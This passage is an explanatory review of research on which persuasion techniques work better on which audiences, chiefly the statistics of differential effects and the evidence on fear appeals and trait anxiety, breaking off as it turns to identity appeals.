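# Which persuasion techniques work on which audiences, human and machine

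## What it means for a technique to work better on one audience

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, intend or do through messages and the way choices are presented, without force or payment. Psychologists, political scientists and marketing researchers study it mainly by experiment, showing different messages to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers. Much of this work bears on whether a health agency or an election campaign should address everyone in the same way or send different messages to different groups, such as anxious and calm people, or young and old. Tailoring messages costs more, and it is worth the extra money only if techniques work differently on different people.

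A technique, in what follows, is a describable way of building a persuasive message or choice. The experiments deal mostly with these kinds:

- A fear appeal depicts a danger and usually recommends a way to avert it, as the warning on a cigarette packet does.
- An identity appeal ties a position or an action to membership of a group, such as a party, a church or a nation.
- The influence principles of the psychologist Robert Cialdini are a short list of everyday levers, among them authority, scarcity, reciprocity (people return favours) and social proof (people copy what others do).
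- Propaganda techniques, in the sense used by researchers who annotate news text, are labels for passages that rely on devices such as loaded language, name-calling or slogans.
- A nudge changes how options appear and leaves the options themselves alone. The standard case is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing.

A cohort is a group of recipients who share a trait that researchers measured before anyone saw the message. A fear appeal can make people anxious, so a researcher who measures anxiety afterwards can't separate the existing trait from the message's effect. A moderator is a trait or circumstance that changes the size or direction of a technique's effect. The differential effect, which statisticians call an interaction, is the technique's effect in one cohort minus its effect in another. General susceptibility, by contrast, is how easily a cohort is persuaded,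 whatever the technique.

Matching means choosing or wording a message to fit a trait of its recipient. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, noted that most research on matching supports it, but they described cases where it backfired. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, limited the idea to cases where the content, source or setting of a message fits the people who receive it. A campaign that picks out likely supporters and sends them all a general reminder to vote has selected an audience without matching the message to it.

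### The two-by-two comparison

Suppose a clinic gives a frightening leaflet about a disease to anxious people, and 60% of them then agree to take a test. It is tempting to conclude that fear works well on the anxious. But perhaps 50% would have agreed after reading a bland leaflet, and perhaps calm people respond to the frightening one just as strongly. The claim needs four numbers, and the clinic has one. Here is an invented set that fits the story:

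| Share agreeing to the test | Control leaflet | Fear appeal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious people | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Less anxious people | 35% | 45% | +10 points |

Anxious people agree more often than others after the fear appeal (60% against 45%), but they also agreed more often to begin with (50% against 35%). The fear appeal raises agreement by 10 points in both groups, so the differential effect is (60 − 50) − (45 − 35) = 0. Anxiety predicts who takes the test, but it doesn't change how well the fear appeal works.

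Even a differential effect above zero would leave open whether fear has any special hold on the anxious, because they might simply be easier to persuade. To separate the two, an experimenter has to try a second technique on the same cohorts. Suppose the effects, each against a control message, come out like this:

| Effect on agreement | Fear appeal | Factual appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious people | +10 points | +8 points |
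| Less anxious people | +5 points | +4 points |

The fear appeal and the factual appeal each have twice as much effect on anxious people as on others, which is the pattern of general susceptibility. A persuader has no reason to write a separate leaflet for each group, because the fear appeal works better than the factual appeal in both. At most, a clinic with a small printing budget could use this pattern to decide whom to reach first.

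If the last figure were 7 instead of 4, the factual appeal would work better on calm people, and the fear appeal would still work better on anxious ones. Matching the leaflet to the audience would then help, but only slightly. With equally large cohorts, sending either leaflet to everyone would gain 7.5 points on average, while matching would gain 8.5.

The other case in which a persuader should send different messages is a reversal, where a technique persuades one group but backfires with another. Druckman describes an experiment by Flores and Coppock that compared Spanish-language campaign advertisements with the same advertisements in English. The Spanish version raised support for the candidates among bilingual speakers and lowered it among people who spoke only English. A campaign that measured only the average effect would have missed both changes.

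The choice of comparison message can also create an apparent benefit from matching. Many experiments compare a matched message with a mismatched one and attribute the difference to matching. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance*, pointed out that a mismatched message may do harm, as when liberals read an appeal to conservative values, and that only comparison with a neutral message can separate this harm from the benefit of matching. In their political experiment, with 1,101 American adults, mismatched messages reduced persuasion more than matched ones increased it. Where this is true, one neutral message for everybody may work nearly as well as a set of matched ones and cost much less to produce.

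### How many people the comparison needs

Differential effects are much harder to measure than effects. Take a message that raises agreement from 40 to 46% in one cohort and from 40 to 44% in another, so that the true differential effect is 2 points. An experimenter recruits 1,000 people for each of the four cells, 4,000 in all. A percentage estimated from a sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share and n the number of people, and the variances of the four cells add up:

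√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.54 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 1,000] = √(0.9748 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is therefore about 3.1 points, larger than the difference itself.

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires the true value to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The usual significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors, and another 0.84 puts 80% of estimates past it. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore requires a standard error of 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.714 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the standard error from 3.12 to 0.714 points takes (3.12 / 0.714)² ≈ 19 times as many people, or about 19,000 per cell and 76,000 in the experiment.

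Detecting the same message's average effect of 5 points takes only about 760 people per cell, while detecting the differential effect takes 25 times as many. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explained why interactions need larger samples. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, and the sample must be 16 times as large to compensate. Several readers objected that an interaction need not be half the size of the average effect. Gelman (2023) granted this in a follow-up post under the same title and worked through other cases. With effects of 30 and 10 in the two groups, the factor falls to 4, and with 40 and 0 it falls to 1. The factor of 16 is a default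 for treatments that work fairly steadily across people, and it seems right for most of the messages considered here.

If researchers run the experiment above with only 1,000 people per cell, they have roughly a 10% chance of a significant result. The estimate must exceed 6.1 points, three times the true difference, to be significant. Similarly, in Gelman's simulation of a study with 10% power, significant estimates were more than three times too large on average. With 50 people per cell, a common size in older laboratory work, the observed difference has to exceed 27 points. When a study of that size reports a striking moderator, the true effect may be enormous, but I would guess the result is more often noise, since almost nothing else could have passed the threshold.

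Many small studies still find interactions, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, ranked a flexible search for moderators as the most likely reason. After a disappointing result, the researcher splits the sample by further traits until one gives a significant result. Someone who tests 20 unrelated traits, none of which matters, has a 64% chance of at least one significant finding.

The second mistake on the blog's list is to conclude that two audiences differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. In the worked example, the 6-point effect in the first cohort is significant and the 4-point effect in the second is not, each with a standard error of 2.2 points. A careless report would say that the message works only on the first cohort, although the difference between the two effects is 2 points, with a standard error of 3.1. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous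 Treatment Effects*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, warns against this reading and recommends testing the difference directly. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) does this. In that experiment, leading people to see a chatbot as biased against their party made it less effective at correcting economic misconceptions. The effect looked larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the direct test gave a p-value of 0.40, and the paper claims no difference between the parties.

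Reversals take far fewer people to detect. If a message raises agreement by 5 points in one cohort and lowers it by 5 in the other, the differential effect is 10 points, and about 750 people per cell are enough to detect it. Experiments of ordinary size therefore have a fair chance of finding reversals, the pattern that would matter most to a persuader.

### What the numbers measure

The examples so far use percentage points, which suit yes-or-no outcomes, but many experiments use rating scales. To compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a hundred-point one, researchers calculate Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The 6-point and 4-point effects above correspond to a d of about 0.12 and 0.08.

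Which cohort looks more persuadable can depend on the measure. Suppose a message raises agreement from 40 to 46% in one cohort and from 80 to 84% in another. The first cohort moved more in percentage points, but the message won over a fifth of those who didn't already agree in the second cohort and only a tenth in the first. A cohort where most people already agree has little room to rise in percentage points, whatever the technique. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025), a study of televised election debates, reports an estimated upper limit on the debates' effect of below 1% of all voters, but 3.4% when those already persuaded are excluded.

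Studies also measure different outcomes, some of which require more of the recipient than others. An attitude is a judgement that something is good or bad, an intention is a plan to act, and behaviour is the act. In an experiment on volunteering, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues measured attitudes with four questions about how good or enjoyable the work would be, and intentions with six about willingness to do it. They then asked for a yes-or-no decision in response to an imagined telephone call from the organisation, but even a yes didn't commit anyone to volunteering. Druckman reports a study that measured behaviour, in which Gerber and colleagues raised voter turnout by 8.1 percentage points when they arranged for neighbours to learn who had voted. A moderator may change a technique's effect on attitudes but not on behaviour, so it matters which of the two a study recorded. Some studies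 record neither and ask people how persuasive they find a message, which, as Druckman notes, can differ from how much it persuades them.

### Traits that nobody assigned

An experimenter can assign messages at random but usually can't assign anxiety, age or political party. This limits what we can conclude when a message works better on one audience. If a fear appeal works better on anxious people than on calm ones, the reason could be their anxiety, but they may also be younger or in poorer health, and either difference could explain the result. Kam and Trussler (2017), in *At the nexus of observational and experimental research*, observed that experimenters too easily ignore such confounds because randomly assigning the message makes the whole study seem safe.

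Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, distinguishes two claims that researchers often confuse. The first is that an effect differs between people with and without a trait. The second is that the trait causes this difference, so changing the trait would change the effect. He gives the example of a study by Huddy and colleagues, in which messages about a looming election defeat made strong partisans angrier than weak ones. The study described this as an effect of partisan identity, though nobody had assigned identity at random, and strong partisans differ from weak ones in many other ways.

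The first claim is enough for a campaign that only needs to know where to send a leaflet, since it need not care why the leaflet works better on anxious people. The second claim matters to anyone who wants to explain the result or apply it to a new population, where anxiety may be associated with different characteristics. Bansak proposes comparing people who are alike in their other measured characteristics, assuming that no unmeasured differences remain. Researchers can also induce a state at random, for instance by prompting some participants to think about accuracy and others about party loyalty. This supports a causal claim about a passing state, but a lasting trait may work differently. Even when a trait is known to matter, Fu and Slough (2024) showed in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* that differences in effects between subgroups cannot identify the mechanism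 without a further assumption, which researchers generally leave unstated.

### How much effects vary in ordinary experiments

*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) is the broadest check on all this. It covers 27 survey experiments that other researchers had run on nationally representative American samples, and repeats of the same experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Together these made 54 datasets with 101,745 responses. For each experiment, the paper estimates the effect separately in up to 16 subgroups, defined by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race.

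They then compared each subgroup's effect in the original with its effect in the repeat, making 393 comparisons. The two effects differed significantly in 59 of these, and in none were both significant but in opposite directions. This shows that the results generalize from one sample to another, but it doesn't compare the subgroups with each other. For that, the order of the subgroups within each experiment is more useful. If older people, for example, really were the most responsive subgroup, they should have responded most strongly in both the original and the repeat. But the subgroup estimates clustered around the overall average, and their ranking in one sample did little to predict their ranking in the other, as we would expect if the differences between subgroups were largely due to chance.

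A smaller and more recent check points the same way. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024)

 reports subgroup results for five replicated experiments. Of the 30 subgroup differences among human participants in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, two had confidence intervals that excluded zero, where chance alone would produce about 1.5. The paper adds that its samples may be too small to detect real differences, and the arithmetic above suggests that they are.

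Coppock and colleagues also conceded that their subgroups were small and their categories coarse (they had to divide race into white and nonwhite), and they expected larger samples to reveal real variation. But they argued that differences detectable only in larger samples cannot be large. That seems right for the traits they examined, and it makes reversals between, say, men and women unlikely.

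Druckman thinks the work is valuable but objects to a wider reading of it, including the later claim that voters of all kinds change their views in similar ways. The experiments used general messages that were not designed for particular recipients, so similar effects across recipients are to be expected. The traits studied were mostly those that surveys routinely collect. They did not include trait anxiety, strength of group identification or personality, which most theories of matching rely on.

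## Fear appeals and anxious people

Health agencies have used frightening messages for decades, and part of the long debate about these messages is over whom they frighten. Trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel anxious, as opposed to anxiety at a particular moment. Researchers often measure it with Charles Spielberger's questionnaire, in which people rate 20 statements for a total score between 20 and 80.

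*Fear Appeal in Traffic Safety Advertising* (Janssens and De Pelsmacker, 2007) gives good reasons to expect a fear appeal to move people with high anxiety scores either more or less than others. It could move them more because anxious people pay more attention to threatening information than calm people do, especially when the threat is mild. A warning that a calm person skims past may hold an anxious person's attention.

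A person who is already fearful may become more concerned with relieving the fear than with avoiding the danger. The quickest way to relieve it is to stop reading, forget the message or decide that the risk is exaggerated. Psychologists call this defensive avoidance. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, a review of such messages, Janis and Feshbach described it in 1953 as one of three reactions to alarming topics, along with inattention and aggression towards the person delivering the message. If anxious people react this way more than others, fear appeals should persuade them less and might backfire.

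### Witte's model and what it implies about anxiety

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why fear sometimes persuades people and sometimes makes them resist. In the model, a person who receives a fear appeal makes a sequence of judgements.

The recipient first appraises the threat by judging how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely they are to suffer it (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they stop there and the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they become afraid and go on to appraise efficacy by judging whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

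Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, describe a model in which people's response to a fear appeal depends on how the perceived threat compares with the perceived efficacy. People who think they can deal with the threat try to control the danger, while people who think they can't deal with it try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives examples from vaccination. Someone controlling the danger looks for information or plans to get the vaccine, while someone controlling the fear avoids the message, rejects it or plays down the disease.

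Trait anxiety isn't one of the model's steps, but we can work out what it should do by asking how it changes the two appraisals. Suppose perceived threat and perceived efficacy both run from 0 to 10. People ignore any threat below 3. Above that, they act on the message if efficacy exceeds threat and defend themselves if it doesn't. Suppose also that an anxious person sees every threat as 2 points greater than a calm person does. With invented scores, three messages would then have these effects:

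| Message | Efficacy | Calm person | Anxious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat, weak advice | 6 | Threat 2: ignores it | Threat 4: acts |
| Strong threat, weak advice | 6 | Threat 5: acts | Threat 7: defends |
| Strong threat, good advice | 8 | Threat 5: acts | Threat 7: acts |

The mild message persuades only the anxious person, as the argument from attention predicts. The strong message with weak advice persuades only the calm person, as the argument from defensive avoidance predicts. With good advice, the strong message persuades both. But an anxious person who also doubts their ability to cope responds defensively even when the advice is good. Taking 2 points off the anxious person's efficacy in the last row leaves it at 6, below the threat of 7.

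So the model is consistent with either of the rival predictions. It implies that the effect of anxiety depends on how frightening the message is and how good its advice is, which makes it hard to refute. An experimenter who shows one fear appeal to anxious and calm people could use the model to explain any result afterwards, whether the appeal works better on the anxious people, worse or equally well. To test the model, the experimenter would have to vary both threat and efficacy and predict the point at which anxious people will switch from acting on the advice to reacting defensively. Other explanations of fear appeals haven't done better. Moussaoui and colleagues report that Mongeau, reviewing the field, repeated a conclusion he and Boster had reached in 1984, that none of the available explanations fitted the evidence.

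### The average effect

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It covered 127 articles, which contained 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If 40% of people would agree to something after the comparison message, an effect of this size corresponds to about 53% agreeing after the fear appeal.

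The average describes the effect of more fear against less, because some experiments compared a frightening message with a milder one. Where an experiment had several versions, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the most frightening with no message, a neutral one or the least frightening one, in that order of preference. They also distinguished the fear a message depicts from the fear people feel. Felt fear rose by one standard deviation (d = 1.00) in the 71 samples where researchers measured it, far more than the persuasive outcomes did.

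For each possible moderator, they averaged the studies at each level and checked whether the confidence intervals overlapped. These are some of the results:

| What differed between studies | Average effect (d) | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the action works or is feasible | 0.43 with, 0.21 without | Yes |
| Recommended action | 0.43 for doing something once, 0.21 for doing it repeatedly | Yes |
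| Culture | 0.47 in collectivist countries, 0.26 in individualist ones | No |
| Purpose of the action | 0.35 for detecting a problem, 0.27 for preventing one or improving health | No |
| Recipients' own behaviour | 0.30 if not yet following the advice, 0.34 if already doing so | No |

The average age of the sample made no detectable difference. Sex was the only audience trait that did. Effects were about 0.03 larger for every additional 10 percentage points of women, which would put an all-female sample about 0.3 above an all-male one. Because women report more anxiety than men on average, this is indirect support for the idea that fear appeals suit anxious people, but it is weak, since studies with many women also differed from the others in topic and country. For instance, sixteen of the all-female samples came from one Japanese researcher, Fukada, and most of these showed large effects.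 A better test is to compare men and women within the same experiment, which six articles in the meta-analysis allow. Women responded clearly more strongly in two of them, the sexes hardly differed in three, and women responded less strongly in the sixth, where no group had more than 17 people.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether too much fear backfires. In 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well as the moderate one (d = −0.05). They concluded that more fear stops helping beyond some point but does no harm. But the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the most frightening message could still be less effective than the moderate one by as much as the average effect of fear appeals.

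The meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but that conclusion is about averages over the moderators it tested, and trait anxiety wasn't one of them. Chance accounts for only about 15% of the variation among the results, which range from −1.57 among smokers in a 1966 study to 3.01 in a dissertation on a vaccine. Fear appeals work much better in some experiments than in others, for reasons the meta-analysis mostly leaves unexplained.

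### The dispute over efficacy

Peters, Ruiter and Kok published a narrower meta-analysis in 2013, limited to experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. If that is right, the many campaigns that focus on the harm with little advice on what to do are ineffective or even counterproductive.

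Tannenbaum and colleagues answered that fear appeals without a statement about efficacy still had a positive average effect, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.29. According to Moussaoui and colleagues, Kok and colleagues later maintained that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and seven published comments followed, one co-written by Albarracín, an author of the larger meta-analysis. Among public bodies, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

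The two meta-analyses reached similar conclusions. Both found that fear works better with efficacy than without it, but they differ over whether its effect without efficacy is small or zero. Some of that difference probably comes from what each of them counted. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained a statement about efficacy, but a message without one can still reach people whose efficacy is already high, such as those who already know how to wear a seat belt. The choice of outcomes also matters. Peters and colleagues included only studies that measured behaviour, whereas the larger meta-analysis averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, whichever a study had measured. In its separate results for behaviour, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger had an effect between −0.08 and 0.42, so the effect may be zero. Messages that stressed both severity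 and personal risk had an effect between 0.24 and 0.63.

The studies with efficacy statements may have differed from the others in many ways, which weakens the comparison of 0.43 with 0.21. About 16 articles in the meta-analysis provide stronger evidence because they varied efficacy within an experiment. In 13 of them, fear had a larger effect when efficacy was higher. For example, Wong and Cappella found that fear had no effect on smokers' intentions to quit among the 277 people in the low-efficacy condition (d = −0.01), but a large effect among the 278 in the high-efficacy condition (d = 0.81). The standard error of the difference is about 0.17, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In a 1966 experiment that measured behaviour, Chu found effects of 0.36, 0.52 and 1.71 at low, medium and high efficacy, with more than 230 people at each level.

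There are exceptions. Wurtele and Maddux found that a fear appeal about exercise had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy message and −0.11 with a message about self-efficacy, but they had only 40 people in each comparison. Moussaoui and colleagues tested three versions of a Red Cross online course on 230 people, most of them in Mexico. One version described only the harm done by unhealthy habits, and the other two added practical advice before or after the harm. Intentions to change didn't differ detectably between the versions. But the experiment couldn't show whether advice makes fear more persuasive, because every version included the threat, and about 75 people per version were enough to reliably detect only medium or larger effects.

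An earlier meta-analysis is consistent with most of these experiments. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) concluded that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages changed behaviour the most, while those with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. Witte's model predicts this pattern, but the result concerns the average recipient and leaves open whether anxious people become defensive sooner.

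### Direct tests of trait anxiety

To find out, we need experiments that report the effect of fear separately for anxious and calm people. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not analyse anxiety, but their meta-analysis includes two old experiments that divided participants by it. Janis and Feshbach (1954) measured attitudes and behaviour within two weeks of the message. Wheatley and Oshikawa (1970) studied positive and negative advertising appeals and measured attitudes on the same day.

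The same table includes a third experiment, on a closely related trait. In 1980 Hill and Gardner compared repressors, who tend to push threatening thoughts away, with sensitizers, who tend to dwell on them. Sensitizers usually score high on anxiety questionnaires. In the table below, a negative differential effect means that fear worked less well on the more anxious group. The numbers of people are in brackets.

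| Experiment | Less anxious | More anxious | Differential effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janis and Feshbach | −0.14 (80) | −0.68 (51) | −0.54 |
| Wheatley and Oshikawa | 0.30 (49) | −0.14 (47) | −0.44 |
| Hill and Gardner | −0.59 (27) | 0.44 (25) | +1.03 |

None of the three differential effects is statistically significant (their standard errors are about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.56), although the first two experiments suggest that fear backfires on anxious people. Weighting those two by their precision gives a combined estimate of −0.50 (95% confidence interval −1.03 to 0.04). Adding the third brings the estimate to −0.21 (−0.69 to 0.27). Hill and Gardner found the opposite pattern to Janis and Feshbach, so readers' conclusions may depend on which study they read first.

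Witte and Morrison (2000), in *Examining the influence of trait anxiety/repression‐sensitization on individuals' reactions to fear appeals*, used messages promoting condoms to prevent AIDS to test whether trait anxiety moderates the effect of fear appeals or works indirectly, through people's appraisals. Anxiety influenced how people perceived both the threat and the efficacy of the recommended action, as the derivation from Witte's model assumes. But it had no detectable influence on attitudes, intentions or behaviour, whether directly, indirectly or in combination with the message. It also did not affect whether people felt manipulated or disparaged the message.

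Defensive avoidance was the exception, since it varied with a person's usual level of anxiety whichever message they saw. This result is too weak to show that avoidance explains why fear appeals fail with anxious people. For that, a more frightening message would have to increase avoidance more in them than in others, and Witte and Morrison found no such difference in the outcomes that matter to a campaign.

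Janssens and De Pelsmacker reached a more positive conclusion. They gave 197 Belgian students in their last year of school or first year of university a mock newspaper spread containing an advertisement against speeding. One version showed a crashed car with an injured person inside but no blood, and the other showed the blood-covered face of someone in intensive care. Both carried the same slogan and advice to drive safely. The surrounding articles were either good news or bad news, since the mood of a page may affect how people respond to an advertisement. The students read for up to three minutes, handed back the pages and then filled in a questionnaire.

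The bloody picture attracted more attention than the milder one (2.37 against 1.56 on a scale from −3 to 3) but didn't make attitudes to speeding any more critical. Trait anxiety may have mattered for attention, since calm students paid more attention to the bloody picture while anxious students paid about equal attention to both, but this interaction wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.084). The interaction between fear and anxiety had practically no effect on attitudes (t = 0.17).

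Janssens and De Pelsmacker emphasised a three-way interaction between fear, anxiety and the surrounding news (p = 0.038). With the milder picture, bad news improved anxious students' attitudes to speeding and made no difference to calm students. With the bloody picture, bad news improved calm students' attitudes. They took this to mean that anxious people can bear only a limited amount of negative material before they start defending themselves. They had predicted the pattern for the milder picture. For the bloody one, they had wrongly expected good news to work better on anxious students and the type of news to make no difference to calm ones.

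The experiment has other limitations. The analysis contained six interactions involving anxiety, three for each outcome, and six independent tests have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive. The only questionnaire described in the paper came after the advertisement, so the students apparently reported their general anxiety when some of them had just seen a bloody face, which may have influenced their answers. Both versions of the advertisement carried the same advice, so the experiment couldn't test whether better advice would have helped anxious students.

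The near-zero result for attitudes doesn't prove that anxiety is irrelevant either. With 184 students in the analysis, the 95% confidence interval for how much one standard deviation of anxiety changes the effect of fear runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.3. The average effect of fear appeals in the large meta-analysis is only 0.29. The results are therefore consistent with the advantage of a more frightening message disappearing, or doubling, in people who are moderately more anxious than average.

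### Anxious people and the wording of a choice

A different kind of experiment suggests that anxious people do react more strongly to the wording of a choice. Gu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Trait Anxiety and Economic Risk Avoidance Are Not Necessarily Associated*, had 63 students in Beijing choose repeatedly between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value. The sure option was to "keep 80 points" out of 100 in some trials and the equivalent "lose 20 points" in others. The students chose the sure option in 53% of the "keep" trials and 42% of the "lose" trials.

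Students with higher trait anxiety showed more of this framing effect (correlation 0.32, confidence interval 0.10 to 0.52). Gu and colleagues had found the same relation in an earlier sample of 20. Anxiety was unrelated to how often students chose the sure option under either wording, so anxious students were not more cautious overall. They seem to have responded more to the wording itself.

This fits the idea that anxious people are sensitive to emotional information, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to frighten them. The measure combines attraction to the positive wording with aversion to the negative wording, so it provides little evidence about a special response to threat. Anxious people may be more susceptible to framing of any kind. Participants also faced no danger to their health and had no advice to follow, so they had little reason for defensive avoidance.

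### Vaccines and the pandemic

COVID-19 prompted many new experiments on fear appeals. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 vaccination studies, 35 of them about COVID-19. Of the 38 that measured intention to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear appeals raised it, and four found a negligible or negative effect. Counting significant results is a crude method, because a small study can miss a real effect. The review also covers loss-framed messages, which describe what people could lose by not acting and need not be frightening. Even so, these results seem less encouraging than the average effect of 0.29 suggests.

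In five of the studies Limbu and Huhmann reviewed, the effect of fear on intentions depended on how effective or beneficial people thought the vaccine was, and in two it depended on self-efficacy. The direction did not always match Witte's model. In a study by Nan and colleagues, a loss-framed message outperformed a gain-framed one when people thought the vaccine was not very effective. Limbu and Huhmann do not report trait anxiety as a moderator, although one study found that avoidance motivation, the tendency to steer away from bad outcomes, made a difference.

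*Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Stanulewicz-Buckley and Cartwright, 2024) tested posters from the British government's stay-at-home campaign on 300 adults across two studies. In the first, people saw either a poster that warned "People will die" or one that said anyone could catch and spread the virus. In the second, the posters contrasted losses with gains more cleanly. The wording that stressed losses made people feel worse but didn't make them more inclined to follow the advice.

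Stanulewicz-Buckley and Cartwright measured how vulnerable people felt to the virus and how much they played down the threat, rather than trait anxiety. The questions about playing it down included whether the crisis worried them a lot and whether they often found themselves panicking about it. These answers are closer to a measure of anxiety about one disease than of a lasting trait. They are a poor substitute for trait anxiety in a health emergency, because people who panic about a virus during a pandemic may be responding sensibly to their own risk. A difference between them and others therefore wouldn't show how anxious people in general respond to fear appeals.

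Personal risk can matter in its own right. Siegenthaler, Ort and Fahr (2021), in *The influence of valence shifts in fear appeals on message processing*, recorded people's feelings moment by moment during a fear appeal. People whose feelings shifted from negative to positive during the message had a stronger sense of efficacy afterward, but only if the health problem affected them personally. Higher efficacy went with stronger intentions to follow the advice. Few studies of anxiety have shown a measurable difference between audiences that bears on efficacy, as this one does for personal risk.

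### Anxiety or efficacy

Efficacy is clearly a better-supported moderator of fear appeals than trait anxiety. Several meta-analyses support it, as do most of the experiments that varied it directly. The evidence for trait anxiety consists of a few small experiments that disagree about the direction of the effect, an interaction in one study of Belgian students, and a framing task with no health message. In the most direct test, anxiety changed people's appraisals of threat and efficacy but not their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

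However, most of the evidence on efficacy concerns the message, not the audience. It shows that adding good advice makes a frightening message more persuasive, which is a reason to add it for everyone. It would justify sending different messages to different people only if some audiences already felt able to act and others did not, and if a campaign could tell them apart beforehand. A smoker who has failed to quit five times probably needs different advice from one who has never tried. But researchers have seldom measured whether people felt able to act before they saw the message, which the definition of a cohort requires.

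The claim that fear paralyses anxious people is unproven, but there is too little evidence to reject it. Tannenbaum and colleagues noted that researchers had paid little attention to whether fear appeals work differently on people with different personalities. Related research on neuroticism, a broader trait that includes a tendency to worry, is mostly about whether messages are more persuasive when their wording matches the person's personality.

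Evidence on behaviour is scarce for both questions. In the large meta-analysis, researchers measured behaviour in only about 70 of the 248 samples, sometimes by asking people what they had done. In 194 samples, they took their measurements on the day people saw the message. Limbu and Huhmann likewise list actual vaccination among the neglected outcomes. This gap matters particularly for defensive avoidance, because someone who agrees with a leaflet in the laboratory can still throw it away at home or put off the appointment it recommends.

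A decisive experiment on anxiety could be moderate in size. Under the strongest version of the defensive-avoidance argument, fear raises intentions in calm people and lowers them in anxious people. If each effect were 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with equal groups would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If anxiety only halved the effect of fear, it would need about 5,600. To test Witte's model properly, researchers would also have to vary the quality of the advice. If weak advice produced the full reversal and good advice removed it, about 1,400 people would be enough, an ordinary size for an online survey.

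## Identity appeals and people who identify strongly with a group

Campaigners often assume that appeals to group loyalty work best on the most loyal members. Researchers measure identification with a group separately from membership, because a person can belong to a church, a nation or a party without caring much about it. For example, they ask how important the group is to someone, or how often they say "we" when talking about it. If the assumption is right, news that Democrats support a bill should persuade a devoted Democrat more than a lukewarm one. Loyalty is a reason to choose this technique only if the news also outperforms a plain argument for the bill by a wider margin among devoted Democrats than among lukewarm ones.

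### Why a group's norms should bind its most committed members

Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s, partly from experiments in which people gave more money to strangers from their own group, even though the experimenter had formed the groups on a trivial basis. According to the theory, people base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to and want those groups to compare well with others, so they take an insult to the group partly as an insult to themselves.

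Turner's later self-categorisation theory explains conformity. At any moment, people may think of themselves mainly as individuals or mainly as members of a group. When a group membership is salient, or prominent in their minds, they picture what a typical member thinks and does, and shift their own opinions and behaviour towards that. They need no pressure from others, because the group's norm has become part of how they describe themselves. People who identify strongly with a group should think of themselves as members more often and care more about being good members, so its norms should affect them more.

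Smith and Louis (2008) contrast this with an older view of norms in *Group norms and the attitude-behaviour relationship*. The theory of planned behaviour, a standard model in health psychology, treats a norm as pressure from the people who matter to someone and adds up that pressure across family, friends and colleagues. Norms measured this way predict intentions only weakly. Smith and Louis argue that people follow the norms of whichever group is relevant at the time, rather than combining the norms of all their groups. For example, an academic follows colleagues' norms at work, where talking at length is welcome, and family norms at home, where it isn't.

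Hogg and Reid (2006), in *Social Identity Self Categorization Communication of Group Norms*, point out that people infer a group's norms from what fellow members say and do, as well as from explicit statements of those norms. A propagandist who can pass for a member can therefore suggest a norm without stating it.

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, went further and argued that groups determine what their members think an issue is about. A Republican who learns that the party backs a government job-training scheme may see it as teaching useful skills rather than giving money away. Cohen expected this only where the group is relevant and the facts leave room for interpretation. Abortion and the death penalty leave less room, because most people already know what they think is at stake.

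Discussions of identity appeals often run together three different kinds of message:

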